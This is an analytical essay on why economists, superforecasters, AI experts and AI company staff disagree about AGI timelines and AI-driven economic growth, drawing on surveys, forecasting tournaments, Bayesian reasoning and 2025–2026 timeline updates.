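The table below shows the effect on a single person's forecast. It averages growth over the three scenarios, using the economists' median growth rates for slow and moderate progress (2.0% and 2.6%) and keeping the ratio between the odds of those two scenarios fixed.

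| Chance of rapid progress | Overall forecast if rapid progress means 3.3% growth | Overall forecast if rapid progress means 22% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 12.2% |

An economist who expects 3.3% growth if AI progresses rapidly could become far more confident that it will and barely change their overall growth forecast. For someone who expects 22%, the same increase in confidence more than doubles the forecast. People who expect AI to have modest effects can therefore reasonably find arguments about timelines unimportant, even though few things matter as much to people who expect explosive growth.

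Cunningham's claim can be true of some disputes and false of others. Erdil has long thought that the economy could eventually double every year or two, so he and Kokotajlo argue mainly about when AI will be able to do all the work. Among the economists in the survey, most of whom expect a small gap, the dates hardly affect the growth forecast.

When people disagree about both timing and usefulness, which one matters more depends on who is in the group. Suppose half of a group gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to add one point to growth if it happens, while the other half gives it a 90% chance and expects it to add 20 points. Disagreement about progress then contributes 52 to the variance and disagreement about effects contributes 16, so timing matters more. If both halves instead gave rapid progress a 50% chance, disagreement about progress would contribute nothing and disagreement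 about effects would contribute 45.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey included few people with the most extreme expectations. They also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so that a few very high answers would not dominate the variance. Yet at least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress was rapid. The cap hides some of the disagreement about effects, but it also makes timing seem less important by shrinking the gap between scenarios.

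### Problems with the scenarios

Each scenario combines several kinds of ability. Two people who both assume rapid progress might imagine equally good AI programmers but very different robots, and so forecast different growth. The decomposition would count this as disagreement about effects, even though they are imagining different AI. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

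The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI capability. It covers both AI that barely meets the description in December 2030 and AI that became superintelligent in 2027. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 will probably forecast much more growth, and the decomposition will again count a disagreement about AI as one about economics.

Critics of the three-option format object that it has no option below the slow scenario. That scenario already requires AI to do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots to unload dishwashers. A respondent who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 would have had to choose the same option as someone who expected all of this to happen. Offering such a demanding scenario as the slowest option may also have led respondents to think that fast progress was normal.

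Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides further disagreement about timing. Economists disagreed much more about slow progress than about rapid progress. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3. The median forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are 0.6 points apart, so this disagreement adds roughly (0.3 × 0.6)², or 0.03, to the variance. If it counted as disagreement about progress, disagreement about effects would still be about eight times as large.

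The dates are a bigger problem. The growth forecast for "2030" is an average over 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. AI that arrives in late 2030 cannot raise growth in 2027, although weaker, earlier versions might. Any survey with these dates would probably find little difference in growth between the scenarios, and therefore little effect of timing.

The forecasts for the late 2040s avoid that problem, but the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about the next 20 years of progress. One superforecaster's median forecast was that nobody would be in the labour force by 2050, because AGI would probably have arrived by then and replaced everyone. That counts as a forecast about AI's effects, but it is based mainly on a view about timing. Part of the large disagreement about the labour force in 2050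 may likewise come from different views about timing.

Most of these problems make timing seem less important than it is. They probably don't reverse the result for the economists, whose median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 2.8% if progress is moderate and 3.5% if it is rapid. Because that gap is so small, even large disagreements about timing could not produce very different growth forecasts.

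However, the survey may understate the gap. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Someone who looks at decades of growth between 2% and 4% may hesitate to forecast 15% under any scenario. Respondents had also never experienced a world like the rapid scenario. If they would forecast much higher growth after seeing such AI at work, they disagree with the optimists about AI more than their answers suggest.

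### METR's pilot survey

A much smaller survey included more people who expect extreme effects. In August 2025 METR reported on a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up at least threefold before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

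Most of the two groups' disagreement about the pace of progress disappeared when they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. Under that assumption, the specialists gave a threefold speed-up a 20.5% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 18%.

Specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about AI's effects when both were told to assume faster AI progress. METR asked them about four extreme events, which included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists gave each event more than an 18% chance, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. When told to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which left the superforecasters' estimates low. If both groups had doubled their estimates,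 for example, the specialists would have passed 36% and the superforecasters would still have been below 1%.

This supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion in a group with far more extreme views than their economists had. But the evidence is weak. There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could change a median a great deal. METR chose the specialists for experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, so they were not typical AI researchers. The events also measure upheaval rather than usefulness.

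The participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI. The specialists generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Some superforecasters may have given low odds because they pictured a weaker AI. Others gave reasons that would apply even to AGI, such as physical limits on how fast energy use can change and the likelihood that people would step in to prevent a disaster.

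A question about strong AGI in wide use, using the "Common Ground" essay's definition, would remove much of this ambiguity. But it would probably also turn some of the disagreement about effects back into disagreement about timing.

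## Why does argument not close the gap?

In a 2022 tournament and a smaller 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people keep disagreeing this much simply because they have never properly listened to each other. Both times, it gave people with opposing views good reasons to understand each other's arguments, and the two sides finished about as far apart as they had started.

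### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mainly covered threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The experts came from several fields that study such threats, not only AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

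The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could also earn more by correctly predicting what the other group would say, which is hard to do without understanding its best arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, which should have led the two groups to converge on good forecasts.

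One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. That is half the rate economists usually call explosive, but several times faster than the world economy grows now. The median superforecaster initially put the probability at 5%, and the median AI expert put it at 25%. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The experts' median had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

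Perhaps the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. They had dozens of topics to cover, and one later cited the effort the tournament demanded as a reason for not engaging more.

### Who forecast better

The tournament included short-term questions so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check the forecasts. When it did, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

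| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. This would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the four results were independent, but they probably weren't, because faster improvement in language models would have raised all four.

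The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

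The Institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. That comparison covered risks such as human extinction, not economic growth, and many of the short-term questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, neither group can cite its overall record as a reason for the other to change its view.

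### Two months of closer argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results. The 22 participants disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The median forecast was 20% in the "concerned" group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

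Each participant spent between 20 and 80 hours on the study and had to summarise the other side's main arguments well enough to satisfy that side. Neither side moved much towards the other.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides' forecasts closer, but only among questions that would be answered by 2030. The average gap between the two sides was 22.7 percentage points. Based on the participants' own estimates, the best of these cruxes would narrow it by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

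A figure that small is less surprising than it looks, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. Suppose a concerned person's forecast is 20%, and would rise to 30% if AI passed some test of dangerous abilities by 2030 and fall to 10% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent only if that person thinks AI has an even chance of passing. Suppose a sceptic also thinks the chance is even, and would go from 0.1% to 0.15% if AI passed and to 0.05% if it didn't. The gap between them would then be 29.85 points if AI passed and 9.95 if it didn't. The average of the two is 19.9, the same as the gap today.

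A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. The best crux narrowed it so little because the sides expected much the same events by 2030, or because those events would barely change their minds. This fits the study's other main finding, that the groups disagreed most about the longer-term future.

This study was about catastrophe, so its numbers don't apply to forecasts of growth or AGI. But many hours of discussion did not close the gap between participants, so a lack of exposure to the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the disputes over growth and AGI either. The finding about cruxes is less applicable. Growth would probably pass through 5% and 8% on its way to 15%, whereas a catastrophe could come without smaller ones first, so we should learn more about growth than about catastrophe in the next few years. The Institute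 also chose the 22 people because they disagreed, and such a group may be unusually hard to persuade.

### Weak arguments and strong priors

The August 2026 essay in Asterisk Magazine offers an explanation for both results. It has no byline, but its writer took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth and identifies as a sceptic, so it is probably by Matt Clancy. The writer thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. People start with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing new evidence, and weak evidence should not move them far from it.

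The writer acknowledges that this would be circular if a weak argument simply meant one that fails to persuade, so the essay examines some of the arguments themselves. The first is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes or barely changes depending on the assumptions. Readers who already expect explosive growth will tend to find the assumptions that produce it more plausible, and sceptics will prefer the others, so the model gives neither group much reason to change their minds. The writer thinks people's starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI.

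Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both groups in the tournament see evidence that is three times more likely if growth will exceed 15% than if it won't. The superforecasters start at 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39, so their odds become 3 to 39, which is about 7%. The experts start at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so their odds become 3 to 3, which is 50%. The superforecasters would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 39 to reach 50%.

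| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.0% | 28.6% | 25.6 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 50% | 42.9 |
| 10 | 20.4% | 76.9% | 56.5 |
| 39 | 50% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| 117 | 75% | 97.5% | 22.5 |

Two people can therefore see the same evidence, agree on how strong it is, move in the same direction and still end up further apart. With these starting points, the gap in percentage points doesn't fall below its original size until the likelihood ratio exceeds 117.

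Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of three, would have a combined ratio of 81 and raise the superforecasters' estimate to about 68%. But arguments about AI are seldom independent. Several of the arguments for explosive growth rely on the claim that machines will be able to replace nearly all workers, so someone who doubts that claim has reason to doubt all of those arguments.

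Priors can't explain everything that happened in the tournament, though. When the superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5%, they behaved as if they had seen evidence about twice as likely in a world without such growth as in one with it. The same evidence, judged in the same way, would have taken the experts from 25% to 14%, but they didn't move. The two groups may have responded to different things or judged the same arguments differently, or the superforecasters may have moved closer to one another regardless of what the experts wrote. We can't tell from the medians which of these happened.

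### Different views of history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that priors come largely from beliefs about history. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They think the two camps disagree less about technical facts than about three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological progress takes over the long run.

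Technical arguments may have little effect. In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued that people could be more certain that a technological "singularity" would happen than of how it would happen. He said the process couldn't yet be predicted and wasn't important. Someone who believes this has little reason to change their mind when a particular AI method fails.

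The inventor Ray Kurzweil allows for such failures more explicitly. He accepts that each technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, but he thinks each new technology builds on earlier ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. On this view, a slowdown in language models would mean only that another technology was about to take over. A sceptic could reply by citing the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

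A simple calculation shows how much the choice of history can matter. Suppose someone knows only that world growth has not exceeded 15% in any of the past n years, and treats every year alike. A standard result in probability theory, the rule of succession, then puts the chance of exceeding it at least once in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1).

When the tournament took place, 78 years remained before 2100. The rule gives 28% if someone counts only the past 200 years, and 0.8% if they count 10,000 years, back to roughly the beginning of farming. Neither is a good forecast, because the rule ignores everything people know about AI and about what makes economies grow. But the choice of period alone produces a gap slightly larger than the one between the experts and the superforecasters. Someone who noticed that growth has sped up over those 10,000 years might give a probability above 28%.

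Fisher and Severini base their case on a close reading of well-known figures' writing. This is good evidence that people use such beliefs to defend their forecasts, but not that the beliefs came first. Someone might be impressed by AI first and then adopt Kurzweil's view of history because it fits.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, has the best recent data on how two groups' expectations differ. The researchers, who include the growth economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. They surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey.

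The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about 2030, and about how much time AI saves.

| Question | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the person's current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of the person's working hours that AI will be able to cover by 2030 | 28%, among workers | 75% |
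| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues found that staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in both groups. They conclude, as Park reports, that staff and the public have had different experiences of what AI can do, but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

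The growth figures are weaker evidence than the rest. The researchers calculated them by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so the figures cannot reflect any disagreement between the two groups about how the economy works. Much of the growth also seems to come from the model. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which asked people for their own growth forecasts, the public's median for the late 2020s was 2.4%.

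The comparison has smaller problems too. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff didn't have that option, though they could skip questions. None of this could plausibly explain the gap between 39% and 91%.

The two groups see today's AI in much the same way, so their disagreement over 2030 must come from how they expect AI to change. Staff could expect more because of who chooses to work there, what they stand to gain, or what they see at work.

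### Selection, money and inside knowledge

People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason than others to make a career of it. If this self-selection explains why AI experts are optimistic about AI, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the adversarial collaboration, every member of the concerned group was an expert in a relevant field. That is consistent with self-selection, but also with the idea that studying the subject makes people more concerned.

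The tournament's results on climate technology fit self-selection a little better. The experts expected more than the superforecasters from carbon capture and cheap hydrogen, as they did from AI, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. People may tend to enter fields whose technology they already believe in, though this is only a handful of forecasts. A direct test would ask people what they expect from AI before they join the field and follow them afterwards, and nobody seems to have done this.

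Critics most readily explain the disagreement by financial interest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if people expect a great deal from AI. Marc Andreessen, who himself invests in AI, has accused some of those who warn about it of being "self-interested opportunists" who would profit from regulation that keeps out competitors (quoted in Fisher and Severini).

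All of this shows that people have a financial motive, but not that it changes their forecasts. The belief may also come first, since someone who expects AI to be enormously valuable will be more willing to take a job that pays in shares. The tournament's experts, many of whom worked on risks other than AI, already disagreed with the superforecasters in 2022, when far less money was at stake. A better test would compare the forecasts of employees who do similar work but own very different amounts of shares.

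There is more direct evidence that Anthropic's staff see things at work that outsiders don't. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Someone who watches this happen every day could reasonably expect more from the next four years than someone who uses a chatbot to write emails.

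Published findings like these can also support either side. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An optimist will notice the six-to-one ratio and a sceptic the fact that people still have to read the output, so each may become a little more confident in their existing view.

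If inside knowledge were the main cause of the disagreement, the disagreement should shrink as companies publish more. This is still hard to test because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its October assessment. Inside knowledge probably doesn't explain the 2022 disagreement about growth by 2100, since nobody had private information about the second half of the century.

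### Professional habit and temperament

People also learn at work what to be suspicious of. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it examined.

METR suspects that its staff remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. One such finding came from METR's own 2025 trial, in which programmers expected AI to save them time but took longer with it. This is evidence for the effect of professional habit, because METR's staff test advanced AI for a living and so are familiar with it. But METR is only guessing, and its staff may simply do work that AI speeds up less.

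Economists' training may lead them to forecast less economic growth than AI experts do, even when both are considering the same AI. It teaches them to look for the scarce input that limits production, and to remember how long electricity took to raise productivity. But no study has separated the effect of this training from the effect of who becomes an economist.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI comes from something even more personal, their disposition. He has attributed his own worry about human extinction to being "mildly depressed", as Fisher and Severini recount. Disposition may help explain who expects AI to turn out badly, but it explains less about disagreements over growth and timelines, because a cheerful person and a gloomy one can both expect AGI by 2030.

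Professional habit would be among the easiest of these explanations to test. METR could tell half of its next respondents about the 2025 trial before asking how much AI helps them, then check whether they give lower estimates than the other half.

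## Has new evidence brought the views closer?

Most forecasters who have published several dates for AGI moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later dates in 2025, and earlier dates again in 2026. Tamay Besiroglu didn't make the first shift, and in 2025 Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date while Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved to later ones. Every forecaster in this group who published a new date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. They define AGI somewhat differently, so the direction of each forecaster's change is more informative than the dates.

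The delay in 2025 came even though AI was improving faster than before. The 50% time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains why this still disappointed some forecasters. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training much bigger models, which might have produced a horizon of eight hours by August, but METR measured only two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. At 135 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached eight hours in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

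### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also moved their dates later during 2025, but they have moved them earlier in every update since. The table gives their median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
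| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. New measurements from METR persuaded Kokotajlo that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland made a similar change. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. A good part of his shift therefore came from changing his mind about what the measurements imply.

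Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, yet their medians stayed about two years apart from December to August. Their uncertainty was larger than any of these changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave 80% ranges of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

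METR's November assessment of Anthropic then led both men to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, a more capable system than an automated coder, in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the model's median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

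A model that gave such a low probability to what seems to have happened may have errors that also affect its new dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. The estimate that surprised them is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure for the rise in pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI also caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it multiplied the pace by about 1.3, a result the model would have rated much more likely.

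### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

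AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 a model solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities.

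He thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and settling many conjectures gives them only part of that understanding. AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if nobody understands why. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Others had already identified its main ingredient, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly combines known ideas might find many such designs.

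Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure how much researchers rely on AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Patel, like Lifland and colleagues, relies on METR's assessment for the speed of discovery, so the two changes of mind are not independent evidence that AGI is near.

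Patel's new forecast is almost entirely about timing. He still thinks current models lack the learning abilities they would need to automate office work. In his later discussion of objections, one reader who uses AI at work every day says he sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel and the reader could both be right, since the essay is about AI research and the reader probably does something else. Patel also debated the question for three months before he published, so argument may have helped change his mind.

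### The LEAP panel's second answers

One person's change of mind is weak evidence about experts in general. The LEAP panel is better evidence because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, in the summer of 2025 and nine months later, where AI would be on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040.

| Group | Average level, first survey | Average level, second survey | Change |
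|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. On a logarithmic scale, a rise of 0.20 means about 1.6 times the impact, and 0.39 means about 2.5 times.

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more, and 11% lowered it by more. Much of this movement cancels out in the averages. The question also mixes timing with usefulness. The second survey closed in May, before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

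The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Three days before the second survey closed, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was already within that range. Because the three medians were so close, the result gave no group a reason to defer to the others.

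The latest figure is about a working week, and Faisal reports that it is doubling every 3.6 months. He does not give the success rate for that figure. If it is 50%, and the 50% horizon is still eight times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was in March, the 80% horizon is now about five hours.

People who follow these measurements closely have also misjudged them. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too low and raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She was right to raise it, but she probably raised it too far. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling at the same rate, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December.

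### Have economists moved?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger and colleagues, includes a comparison sample from February 2026 whose members gave rapid progress higher odds than the main respondents did, but whose economic forecasts barely differed. This fits the main survey, in which the median economist expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Evidence that AI is improving quickly can therefore bring economists closer to AI optimists on timing without reducing their disagreement about growth.

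The clearest sign of movement since then is "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers released on 13 July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed the statement, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

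The statement, only three short paragraphs long, begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It warns that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", possibly bringing both mass job losses and big gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

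Some of the signatories are surprising. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* points out that Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson signed after years of playing down fears about AI and jobs. Yann LeCun also signed. Brynjolfsson spoke of "a notable change in the profession".

The change may be smaller than the list of signatories suggests. The statement's two predictions use "may" and "could", so even people who think such a transformation unlikely can sign. In June, a month before signing, Acemoglu still expected AI to add only about 0.55% to productivity over a decade. He still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters say, though recent advances have made him more worried about disruption to office work. He sees the statement as being about the direction of AI, and wrote that the industry's focus on AGI is, in all but name, "an agenda for displacing humans from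 meaningful work".

Opposition to the statement doesn't reliably show what someone forecasts either. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution ridiculed the statement but accepts that AI might have big effects. He objects to asking policymakers to steer a technology before they understand it, and says he is glad nobody did this with the steam engine.

Economists still disagreed about jobs shortly before the statement. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a June *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in employment, five expected losses and three expected gains. Several organisers say they don't know what will happen. Cunningham, who thinks disagreement about growth is mostly disagreement about AI, compared the profession's position to "driving in the fog". Signatures can't show whether economists' growth forecasts have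 changed. To find out, someone would have to ask the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey the same questions again.

### Observations that would separate the views

In his article for AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk proposes measures that could show which economic forecasts are on track. The table lists his suggestions on wages, adoption and research, along with two other measures.

| Observation | What people who expect large, fast effects predict | What people who expect small or slow effects predict | Evidence so far |
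|---|---|---|---|
| Wage gaps between occupations | Gaps shrink faster than retraining could explain, as AI takes on hard tasks too | Pay falls for easy tasks such as copywriting and holds up for nurses, teachers and trades | Measured; no general narrowing by May 2026 |
| Adoption in regulated industries | Use spreads quickly from technology and finance into health care | Use levels off where licensing and liability apply | Partly measured; surveys count light use |
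| Research output per scientist | Output grows with spending on computing, even if the number of scientists doesn't | Output per scientist stays flat or keeps falling | Partly measured; no general rise by May 2026 |
| Productivity growth | Several extra points a year | Between almost nothing and about one extra point a year | Measured; fits most views |
| Pace of AI research | Progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of the work | Gains shrink as human judgement and computing power become bottlenecks | First estimates only; fit both views |

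In May, Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". He adds that people who expect explosive growth never made a claim about 2026.

A study by Davis, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that employment has lagged since late 2022 in the sectors most exposed to AI, but wages there have not fallen. This might mean that AI makes the remaining workers more valuable. Average pay might also have held up because the workers who left earned less than those who stayed. Suppose an occupation has 50 juniors earning $50,000 and 50 seniors earning $100,000, and firms cut the juniors to 30. Average pay rises from $75,000 to $81,250 without anyone getting a raise.

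Shenk's test has another weakness. Where copywriters earn more than home health aides, a fall in copywriters' pay narrows the gap even if AI never affects care work. Pay in the hard jobs alone would be a better guide.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs are most exposed to AI. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a comparison of five measures of exposure by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Two use records of what people do with chatbots. The other three use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's own ratings or the skills named in job advertisements, and they give higher estimates because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI for the work. The five measures differ most on the jobs that people most often call threatened, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

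**Regulated industries.** A hospital can count as an adopter whether it uses AI to transcribe notes or to make diagnoses, so a rising adoption rate in health care would fit either view. The share of diagnoses that AI makes without a doctor's review would distinguish the two views much better. If that share stayed near zero for years after AI had become more accurate than doctors, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion would look right. A rapid rise would show that legal barriers give way once the technology is good enough.

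**Research output.** Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing its first patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. In May, patents per American researcher showed no obvious rise and drug approvals were no faster. Mathematics has changed a great deal since then, but those measures wouldn't reflect it because mathematicians don't patent theorems. An acceleration in medicine would also take time to show up in them. A drug that AI designs this year will spend years in trials, so flat figures until about 2030 would fit both views.

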